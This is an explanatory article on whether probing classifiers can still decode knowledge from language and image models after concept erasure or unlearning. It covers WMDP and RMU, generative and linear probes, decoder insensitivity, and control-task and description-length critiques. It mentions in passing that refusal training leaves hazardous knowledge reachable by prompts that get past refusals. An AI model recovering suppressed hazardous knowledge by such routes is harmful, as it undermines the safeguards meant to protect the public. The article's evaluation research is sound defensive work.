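# Whether probes can still decode a concept after erasure or unlearning

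## What probes, concept erasure and unlearning are

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In early work in the mid-2010s, researchers used probes to look for grammar in word vectors and in the hidden states of translation systems. Researchers now also train probes on models from which someone has tried to remove a concept or a body of knowledge. An engineer might want to keep a classifier from using gender, for example, or remove a model's knowledge of how to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. If a probe can still read the removed information, the removal may have been incomplete, and if it can't, the removal may have worked, but neither result is conclusive, and specialists disagree about how far to trust each.

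*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version has 3,668 questions, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model, scores 31.2% on the biology questions after unlearning with a method called RMU, which is little better than guessing. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden layers after RMU, and these failed to recover the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a probe that writes its answer out in words, and recovered a substantial amount of hazardous content. The two probe results support different conclusions about whether RMU removes the knowledge, and choosing between them requires deciding what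 a probe's success or failure can prove.

### Activations, layers and the output layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Llama-2-7B, a model that comes up below, has 32). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer as a sum:

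h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, also called the "representation" or "hidden state" here. Because each layer adds to what it receives, information that an early layer added can remain in later activations even if no later layer uses it.

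The output layer, which comes last, multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a change in the activation that raises every score by the same amount does not change the probabilities. Unlearning can therefore keep an answer out of the text while the activation still encodes it, provided the output layer is insensitive to the direction that encodes the answer.

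### How researchers train and test a probe

Belinkov (2021) sets out the procedure formally in *Probing Classifiers*. The original model f produces an activation f_ℓ(x) at layer ℓ for an input x. A probing dataset gives each input a label z, and the probe g predicts z from f_ℓ(x). The researcher freezes the model, runs the labelled inputs through it and stores the activations. She then trains the probe on some of these activations and tests it on a held-out set. The probe's correct predictions on the held-out set must come from the activations, what the probe learned in training, or both.

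A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, is hard to judge as high or low without a comparison. Researchers compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, or with the score of a second probe trained on a randomised copy of the network. The second baseline can be high, since several studies in Belinkov's review found that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features.

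For each possible label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and it picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, can also respond to combinations of entries. Suppose two entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" exactly when they match. The average activation is the same for "yes" and "no", so a linear probe trained with the usual loss functions learns to give the same answer for every activation, while a small nonlinear probe can get every case right.

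A generative probe is a whole output layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues copy the unlearned model's own output layer and attach it to an intermediate layer. They train it on 80% of the question-and-answer pairs that the unlearning should have removed, and test it on the other 20%. One of their questions, from a set built on BBC news, asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Llama-2-7B answers 2004 after unlearning with NPO, a method that pushes down the probability of the forgotten answers. The probe at layer 28 gives 2005, which is correct. (That is a single example of the authors' choosing, and the two answers are only a year apart.)

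The generative probe is still linear at each step, computing one weighted sum per vocabulary token. Unlike the probes of Li and colleagues, it must produce the answer in words, and it has far more weights to adjust. Reisizadeh and colleagues call it a strictly stronger measure of leakage because a model can fail a multiple-choice test merely because the ranking of a few candidate tokens has changed. The generative probe is probably more sensitive, but it also has more room to learn from the 80%, so it isn't necessarily more accurate.

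The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the correct continuation, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. Without training, the logit lens cannot memorise answers, but it misses whatever a middle layer stores in a format that the output layer cannot decode. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by fitting the model's final predictions. This target is awkward after unlearning, because the developer has suppressed those predictions.

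### Erasing a concept and unlearning a body of knowledge

Concept erasure edits a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. An engineer collects labelled inputs, such as texts labelled with the gender of the person they describe, uses them to compute a transformation of the activation vectors, and applies it when the model runs. The best-known method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023), makes the average activation identical for every value of the label. No linear probe can then predict the label better than the best constant guess, a property called linear guardedness.

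In unlearning, a developer trains a model's weights to remove the influence of a chosen forget set while preserving the model's behavior on a chosen retain set. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch without the forget set, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model's weights. Retraining takes too much compute for large language models, and the approximate methods have no formal guarantees. Li and colleagues want unlearning because the main alternative, training a model to refuse harmful requests, leaves the knowledge in the model, where anyone who finds a prompt that gets past the refusal can access it.

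RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is near the border between erasure and unlearning because it changes a model's weights to push its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. A preprint of the benchmark paper describes an earlier version called CUT.

The word "concept" also means different things in erasure and unlearning. In erasure, it is a single variable that takes one value from a fixed list for each input, and erasure succeeds if a probe of a specified kind cannot predict that value. In unlearning, it can be a subject such as hazardous biology, which is a loose collection of facts. Each question about the subject has a different answer, so a researcher has to choose a variable for the probe to predict before training it.

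Researchers have tested what remains after unlearning in ways that measure different things. Li and colleagues had their probes choose among the four options of a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh and colleagues dropped the wrong options, asked for the right answer in words and had a language model grade the leakage from 1 to 4. Goel and colleagues found that linear probes could still predict whether a text belonged to the forget set after every major unlearning method they examined. That result may be weak evidence that a model can still answer questions about a text, because the model could keep enough of a trace to mark the text as familiar without being able to answer anything about it. The forget and retain sets also differ in content. In TOFU, one of the two benchmarks Goel and colleagues used, the two sets describe different fictitious authors, so a probe might separate the texts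 by subject without relying on what the model remembers.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Much of the dispute uses the language of information theory. The mutual information between a label Z and an activation A is the amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the activation A, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no label whose two values are equally common has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information is one bit if the activation determines the label and zero if the two are independent. If the activation indicates the right value nine times in ten, with no sign of when it is wrong, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

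The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no function of the activations holds more information about a label than the activations do: I(Z; g(A)) ≤ I(Z; A). A probe's guess is such a function, so if a probe is right on 90% of new yes-or-no cases, and there are enough cases to trust the figure, the activations hold at least 0.53 bits about the label, however complicated the probe is. Goel and colleagues also relate a probe's accuracy to the information in the activations, using Fano's inequality. Their version gives no usable bound for a two-valued label, because its right-hand side never rises above zero, but a sharper version gives the 0.53 bits. Belrose and colleagues apply the data-processing inequality to a model's output, which cannot hold more information about a concept than the hidden states do. Removing all information about the concept from the hidden states therefore removes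 it from the output too.

A failed probe puts no upper limit on the information in an activation. In the example of the matching signs, the activation holds the full bit, but the linear probe extracts none of it. The inequality also limits the activations to the information in the input text, but this doesn't constrain them for a biology question. Each question has one right answer, so its text already fixes the answer and, in the strict sense, holds all the information about it. A network ignorant of biology could therefore carry full mutual information about the answers by passing the question along. Mutual information doesn't account for how easily the answer can be extracted, which for a question like this is most of what people mean by knowledge. Belrose and colleagues measure usable information instead, which counts only what a stated family of probes can extract.

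### Two errors and four views

A probe can succeed even when the model has kept nothing relevant. The probe may have memorised patterns in its training examples, or learned from them the facts it is tested on. The TOFU forget set that Reisizadeh and colleagues used has 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. If a researcher splits such a set by question rather than by author, the probe is trained and tested on the same people. A researcher who took its success as evidence that the model kept the knowledge would then reject an unlearning method that worked.

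A probe can also fail when the model still has the knowledge. The probe may be too simple for how the layer stores the answer, or it may have been trained on the wrong layer or on too few examples. Belinkov quotes some early probing papers that treat low accuracy as a sign that the knowledge is absent; Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. For hazardous knowledge, this error is the more dangerous one because it can lead a developer to release a model that still has the knowledge. Either error could explain the two verdicts on RMU. The linear probes may have missed answers, or some of what the generative probe produced may have come from its training questions.

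Specialists hold four views on how to weigh these risks. One is that any information a probe can decode from the activations is still in the model, so the removal has failed regardless of how the model answers. Critics of probing reply that a high score may reflect the probe's own ability to learn, and they ask for selectivity, meaning accuracy beyond what the same probe reaches on arbitrary labels. A third view, taken in the LEACE paper, is that defeating every linear probe is a meaningful standard, partly because a method can be proved to meet it exactly. Others care more about whether the model uses the information than whether a probe can decode it, and they test this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

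## The view that whatever a probe can decode has not been removed

On this view, removal has failed if a probe can still decode the concept, because the method has only disconnected it from the model's output. Reisizadeh and colleagues take this position on language models, as do several groups on image classifiers.

A researcher fixes a probe's weights before testing it, so its guesses on the test examples depend only on their activations. If the activations had no relation to the label, even a very large probe could do no better on new examples than always guessing the most common label. Above-chance accuracy on a large enough held-out set must therefore come from the activations.

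Decodability also matters in practice because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attach a new output layer to it, so a developer who has changed only the old output layer has protected very little. Some systems expose the activations even without the weights. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different features of the same cases and send activations to one party that holds the labels. That party can analyse the activations directly, whatever the shared classifier outputs.

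### The decoder-insensitivity theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues try to prove that a model can hide an answer completely in its output while its activations keep it. Their theorem concerns the last activation A and the output layer (the "decoder" in their terms), which computes the token scores as WA + b. Take a direction v of length one in the space of activations. Moving the activation one unit along v changes the scores by Wv, a list with one entry per token, and leaves the probabilities unchanged if all the entries are equal. The theorem measures the distance from this case by

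Δ(v) = min over λ of max over tokens i of |(Wv)_i − λ|

which is half the gap between the largest and smallest entries of Wv. A direction is ε-insensitive if Δ(v) ≤ ε.

Now let Z be the concept that the developer wants to remove, such as the right answer to a question. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the activation into four parts:

A = a₀ + (m_Z + e)v + r

Here a₀ is the average activation, m_Z is the average position along v for a given value of the concept, e is the remaining variation along v, and r is everything at right angles to v. They assume that e is Gaussian noise with variance τ², and that e and r are independent of both the concept and the context C (the prompt and the tokens so far). With Y for the next token, the two bounds are:

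I(Z; A) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(m_Z)/τ²)

I(Z; Y | C) ≤ ε² Var(m_Z)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian variable. For example, if m_Z is Gaussian with three times the variance of the noise, the activation contains at least ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit of information about the concept.

The lower bound comes from projecting the activation onto v, which leaves m_Z + e. By the data-processing inequality, this number cannot contain more information about the concept than the whole activation does. Its information about Z is the entropy of m_Z + e minus the entropy of the noise e. By the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of m_Z + e is at least N(m_Z) + τ². Converting this to an entropy and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the bound.

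The upper bound comes from comparing two values of the concept, z and z′. Switching between them changes the scores by (m_z − m_z′)Wv. The softmax cancels any shift common to all the scores, and what remains changes no score by more than ε|m_z − m_z′|. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the divergence between the two output distributions is therefore at most ½ε²(m_z − m_z′)², and averaging this bound over pairs of values gives ε² Var(m_Z).

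The lower bound does not contain W, and the upper bound goes to zero as ε does, so a developer could in principle suppress the output by changing W alone.

A two-dimensional example shows the same thing more simply. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its last activation is (1, z), where z is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The output layer has a row for each of three tokens: (0, 2) for "yes", (0, −2) for "no" and (1, 0) for "unsure". To make the model forget, a developer changes the second column from (2, −2, 0) to (2, 2, 2) and leaves the activations unchanged.

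| Output layer | z | Scores for yes, no, unsure | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | 2, −2, 1 | 0.72, 0.01, 0.27 |
| Original | −1 | −2, 2, 1 | 0.01, 0.72, 0.27 |
| Edited | +1 | 2, 2, 3 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| Edited | −1 | −2, −2, −1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |

After the edit, the probabilities are the same for every question, so prompting or sampling at this step cannot reveal the answer. A probe that checks the sign of the second entry is still right every time. If the two answers are equally common, the activation contains one bit of information about the answer and the output contains none. If the developer had been less exact and left the column at (2.1, 1.9, 2), ε would be 0.1 and the output would leak at most 0.01 in natural-log units, or about 0.014 bits.

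### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but not that NPO, RMU or any other method creates one, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not measure Δ(v) on an unlearned model. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so a trained output layer may have no direction with ε at exactly zero. The theorem also covers only the activation that enters the output layer, while their generative probes read earlier layers as well. If a probe decodes an answer at layer 28 that the model doesn't give, later layers may have suppressed it even if the output layer has no insensitive direction. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the suppression mainly to decoder insensitivity, but neither the theorem nor the probes establish this.

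The assumption about noise is a more serious problem. In the paper's own set-up, the network computes the activation from the context alone, so any variation left once the concept is fixed must also come from the context and cannot be Gaussian noise independent of the context. Taken literally, the assumption would mean that the prompt affects the activation only through the concept. With ε at zero, such a model would be safe but useless, because it would give the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

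The upper bound also measures the wrong quantity. I(Z; Y | C) is the information the output adds about the answer beyond what the full context provides. A network that computes its output from the context alone adds none, so this quantity is zero even if the network answers every question correctly. The relevant quantity after unlearning is the unconditional I(Z; Y), which measures whether the output varies with the right answer across questions.

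The lower bound fails for a different reason. Entropy power is zero for any variable that takes only finitely many values, so the bound reduces to I(Z; A) ≥ 0, which is always true. Yes-or-no answers, multiple-choice answers and free-text answers of limited length all have finitely many possible values, so the bound is uninformative for any real language model.

The worked example still holds, since it needs neither Gaussian noise nor entropy power, and it holds even with some noise. If the second entry of the activation varies around +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe that reads the sign of that entry is correct 97.7% of the time, and the activation must contain at least 0.84 bits of information about the answer. The theorem's central claim is therefore true, but experiments are needed to show whether actual unlearning methods work this way.

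### Probes on the "Who's Harry Potter" model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues ran an early test on a language model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They examined a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. The training text replaced the names and details of the series with generic content. Eldan and Russinovich scored the model on "Familiarity", in which GPT-4 judges whether the model continues a passage with Harry Potter material that the prompt did not contain. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

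Lynch and colleagues suspected that this measure favoured the method, because the training had taught the model to avoid the vocabulary that raises a Familiarity score. They used GPT-4 to build a set of 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, so that the model only had to reply "A" or "B". The set has an easy version and a hard version, whose wrong answers are more plausible and closer to the books. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's activation at the last token, in both the original and the unlearned model.

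On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and on both they were well above the accuracy of the original model's own replies. On hard questions the probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model, though still better than the original model's replies. (Lynch and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the values.)

The result is strong evidence that the unlearning was shallow, but weaker evidence that the model retained knowledge missing from its answers. The unlearned model did almost as well as the original when it answered the two-choice questions directly, and better than the original on short-answer questions. The probes therefore mostly decoded knowledge that also appeared in the model's answers when the questions were in the right format.

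The easy questions are also weak because their wrong answers have less to do with Harry Potter. A probe could learn to pick whichever option sounds more like the books, without any record of the plot. This might explain why the probes were more accurate than the model's own replies, although Lynch and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model contains answers it does not output.

Lynch and colleagues also trained probes without using the right answers. They used contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues for finding a direction along which the two opposite answers to a question receive opposite truth values. They used the labels only afterwards, to decide which end of the direction meant "correct", so these probes had almost no chance to memorise trivia. On easy questions the probes were still more accurate than the original model's replies, although their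 accuracy was much lower in some layers of the unlearned model. On hard questions they barely matched the replies of the models they were trained on, and the results varied from layer to layer. This evidence is the hardest to attribute to the probe's own learning, but it is good only for the easy questions and poor for the hard ones, which are the better test of knowledge.

Retraining gives some support to the idea of a broken connection. When Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, its Familiarity score came close to the original model's. The test covered all seven books, so the new sentences can't have supplied everything directly. But they did supply names and vocabulary, and those count toward Familiarity.

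### Misaligned output layers in image classifiers

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where a whole class is removed and researchers can count how many of its images the network still recognises. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one or more classes from networks trained on three standard image sets. They froze each unlearned network and trained a linear probe on its last activations, using labelled images of both the retained and the forgotten classes. As a simpler check, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest average activation. The table gives the accuracy on test images of the forgotten class after one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was removed from a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The figures are averages over the choice of class.

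| Method | What it does | Output (%) | Linear probe (%) | Nearest class average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Random-label | Trains on forgotten images with random other labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | Perturbs only the weights that matter most for the forgotten class | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
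| SCRUB | Trains away from the original network on forgotten images | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the error on forgotten images and lowers it on the rest | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | Suppresses directions specific to the forgotten class | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

All six methods pass the usual test, but the probe still reaches nearly the original accuracy after Random-label and SalUn, and correctly classifies well over half of the images after the others. Gao and colleagues also tracked both accuracies during Random-label training. The output accuracy on the forgotten class fell almost to zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

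Their explanation is a misalignment between the activations and the output layer. Late in training, an image classifier tends towards a state called neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather around their average, the averages spread out at equal angles, and each row of the output matrix points along the average of its own class. Gao and colleagues prove what happens if someone then unlearns class k by raising its error while the averages stay fixed. With μ_k for the class average, the row for the forgotten class becomes

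w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

so it points directly away from the images it used to recognise. The rows for the other classes shift only a little. Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this picture: the row for the forgotten class moved away from its class average, and the other rows stayed aligned with theirs.

Unlike an output layer that is insensitive to a direction, the output layer in the proof still responds to the forgotten class, but with the opposite sign. If the averages have length one and there are ten classes, an image of the forgotten class gets a score of −(1 − γ) for that class, and any other image gets +(1 − γ)/9. Someone who can see the full list of scores could therefore pick out the forgotten images by their unusually low score for that class, without training a probe. The output in the two-dimensional example above doesn't allow this.

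The proof assumes that unlearning leaves the activations in place, so Gao and colleagues also ran the methods on the output layer alone. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, accuracy on that class fell to 0.01% or less for every method, and accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.1% and 94.5%. The activations in these networks are exactly those of the original, so a probe would score the original 94%. A test of outputs cannot tell this apart from real removal. (The trick does not always work: with three classes to forget, SVD left an accuracy of 68% when applied to the output layer, and 57% when applied to the whole network.)

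Gao and colleagues also tested how much the methods depend on this shortcut. They tied each row of the output matrix to its class average, recomputed every epoch, so that training could no longer rotate the row away from that average. Random-label, which had reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero without this constraint, now left it at 80.7%. UNSIR still reduced output accuracy on that class to 12.9% and probe accuracy to 31.2%, while classifying 91.8% of the other images correctly. Random-label's effect had apparently come almost entirely from the output layer, whereas UNSIR can change the activations when the output layer is constrained.

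Other groups report similar results. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested unlearning at larger scale and found that current methods either ruin the network's representations or only modify the classifier. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods without relying on a new classifier. They identified features specific to each class, adjusted the activations along those features while the network ran, and restored accuracy on forgotten images even in networks that had passed the output tests. However, pushing an activation towards a class's features may supply part of the answer, so this evidence is less direct than it appears.

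### What the view has to assume

Concluding from a probe's success that removal failed assumes that the probe did not learn the answer itself. Held-out accuracy shows that the activations distinguish the test examples, but the probe may have learned during training how to map activations to answers. Gao and colleagues trained their probe on 5,000 labelled images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The network only had to represent those images differently from the others, and the probe could learn the name of the class from the labels. Critics of probing use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn this way.

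*One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by fitting a linear map from the unlearned network's activations to the original network's on a small set of images that includes none from the forget set. The map therefore cannot have memorised the answers for the forgotten images, yet it restored accuracy on them to within 5–15% of the original across 14 unlearning methods. The procedure requires the original network, which supplies the name of the forgotten class and which an outsider with only the unlearned network would not have. The result is still good evidence that the unlearned activations separate the forgotten images much as the original activations did.

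The view also requires that the probe decode the knowledge the developer set out to remove. A network trained to tell ships from trucks will probably separate aeroplanes from both, even if its training data included no aeroplanes, because the shapes differ. When Gao and colleagues retrained their network from scratch without the forgotten class, a linear probe still reached 77% on that class, which they attribute to features that transfer from the other nine. Jung and colleagues accept that, judged by a probe, even a retrained network has failed to remove the class, and they argue that unlearning should make forgotten data unusable rather than imitate such a network. That goal is coherent for someone worried about misuse, but it changes what "removed" means, since the class was never in the retrained network's training data.

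## The view that a probe's accuracy may reflect the probe

Researchers who probed language models for grammar in the late 2010s also had to distinguish what a network had stored from what the probe had learned from its labelled examples. They disagreed about how to do this, and the same disagreement applies to unlearned models.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy at tagging parts of speech shows that the activations encode them or only that the probe has learned the task. To test this, they trained the same kind of probe on labels that the network cannot have encoded and measured its accuracy.

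### Control tasks with random labels

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how common the tags are in real text. If "river" draws "adverb", every "river" in the corpus is labeled an adverb, regardless of context. They train a fresh probe on the same activations to predict these tags and test it on new sentences.

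The random tags are unrelated to grammar or anything else in the network's training data, so the network cannot contain the rule that connects words to tags. The probe has to learn that rule one word at a time, by recognising the word from its activation and storing its tag. This works for most words in the test sentences because they also occur in the probe's training sentences, but the probe can only guess the tags of the rest.

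The measure that Hewitt and Liang take from this is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores well on both tasks can memorise a tag for almost every word. Much of its score on the real task could also come from memorisation, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe scores well only on the real task, it is probably using something in the activations that many words share, such as a direction that separates nouns from verbs.

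### Part-of-speech results for linear and multilayer probes

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus annotated for grammar. The table gives their results for the first contextual layer. For the results in the lower half, they made each probe reduce an activation to ten numbers before making its prediction.

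| Probe | Limit | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

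The six probes' accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other on real tags but spread across almost 30 points on random tags. Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control. Hewitt and Liang conclude that commonly used probes were far larger than the task required, and that the MLP's tiny advantage over the linear probe may come from its greater capacity.

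The number of weights explains only part of this. An ELMo activation has 1,024 entries, so the unrestricted linear probe has about 46,000 weights. The ten-unit MLP with one hidden layer has about 11,000, yet it memorised more of the random tags. The number of weights, which is very high for a generative probe, is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a probe can memorise, and it is better to measure memorisation directly.

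Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help the MLPs. With two hidden layers, selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

Hewitt and Liang do not rule out nonlinear probes. They also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. A two-layer MLP tuned for selectivity reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. They infer that ELMo stores some information about syntax in a form that the simpler probe can't extract.

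They also found that layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to its tag. Comparing a model before and after unlearning carries the same risk. A probe's accuracy could fall because unlearning made the words of a question harder to recognise, even if the knowledge the developer wanted to remove is unchanged.

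### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, object to accuracy itself because it measures how well a probe performs but not how much effort it took to reach that performance. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.07 bits at p = 0.95.

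Counting only these bits would favour an enormous probe that had memorised every label, so the total also has to include the cost of the probe. Voita and Titov do this in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and charges less for weights that need little precision. The online code never transmits the weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no probe at all, and then both parties train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

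L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 16 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. In one case the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, and the probe picks it up quickly. In the other there is no pattern, so the probe has to memorise and improves slowly. (The probabilities are invented for illustration.)

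| Block | Labels | Probability of the right label, simple pattern | Bits | Probability of the right label, memorised | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No probe yet | 2.00 | No probe yet | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.84 | | 9.52 |

On the last 12 labels, both probes put more than half the probability on the right answer every time, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But the memorised labels took about two and a half times as many bits to encode.

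Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a two-layer MLP with 1,000 units per layer. On the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. The variational code, which prunes units the probe doesn't need, gave a similar result. It shrank the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe by hand, whereas training with the variational code found one automatically.

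Accuracy and code length disagreed most at the layer below, where each word has one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. There the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Code length put the two tasks in the opposite order, at 173 kilobits for real tags and 302 for random ones, and Voita and Titov say that accuracy gets this case wrong. But the accuracies correctly reflect what the vector contains, because a random tag depends only on the word, which the vector identifies, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which the vector does not include. Accuracy measures how far the vector determines the tag, and code length also takes into account how hard the rule is to learn.

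Code length was also more stable than accuracy. On the fixed word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of ten probe sizes, while the code was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Code length separated trained from untrained networks more clearly, too. In a second experiment on part-of-speech tagging, a probe reached 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% when random matrices replaced the weights above the word vectors, but the online code was about 50% longer for the random version. The variational and online codes do not always agree. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the trained network's second layer had a slightly longer variational code than the random network's, but a clearly shorter online code.

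Code length has no natural threshold for "encoded" or "removed". It grows with the number of labels and depends on the probe and training procedure, so it is mainly useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R. A probe q gives a probability to each label, and its average cost per label on new data, the cross-entropy, is

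H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label that really remains once the activation is known. The second is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, and it is never negative. Subtracting both sides from H(T) therefore gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and a property, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, whatever the probe's size. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. In their framework, learning the task only brings the probe's probabilities closer to the true ones, which a good estimate requires. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses the same rule to choose probes for locating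 the neurons that encode a property, but acknowledges that ranking probes this way is not the same as finding out how a network organises the information.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task itself. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise poorly, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is a large part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their less selective MLP often tagged words ending in "-s" as plural proper nouns, such as "Systems" in a company name, and took this as a sign that it was less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so a simpler probe would mislead the researcher more often.

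Their argument has a consequence that undermines probing more generally. The data-processing inequality already implies that activations cannot hold more information about a label than the input text does. Pimentel and colleagues add that they almost certainly don't hold less. If a network never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so nothing has been lost:

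I(T; activations) = I(T; sentence)

The assumption is mild because two long vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to be exactly equal, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. It holds for a trained network and generally for one with random weights. If it holds, we know whether the activations encode parts of speech before anyone trains a probe.

The same reasoning applies to unlearning, because a question's text already determines its right answer. Unlearning leaves the mutual information with the answer unchanged unless it makes the network respond identically to different questions. An edit that achieves linear guardedness can also leave it unchanged. If "encodes" means having mutual information with the answer, almost no unlearning method could succeed.

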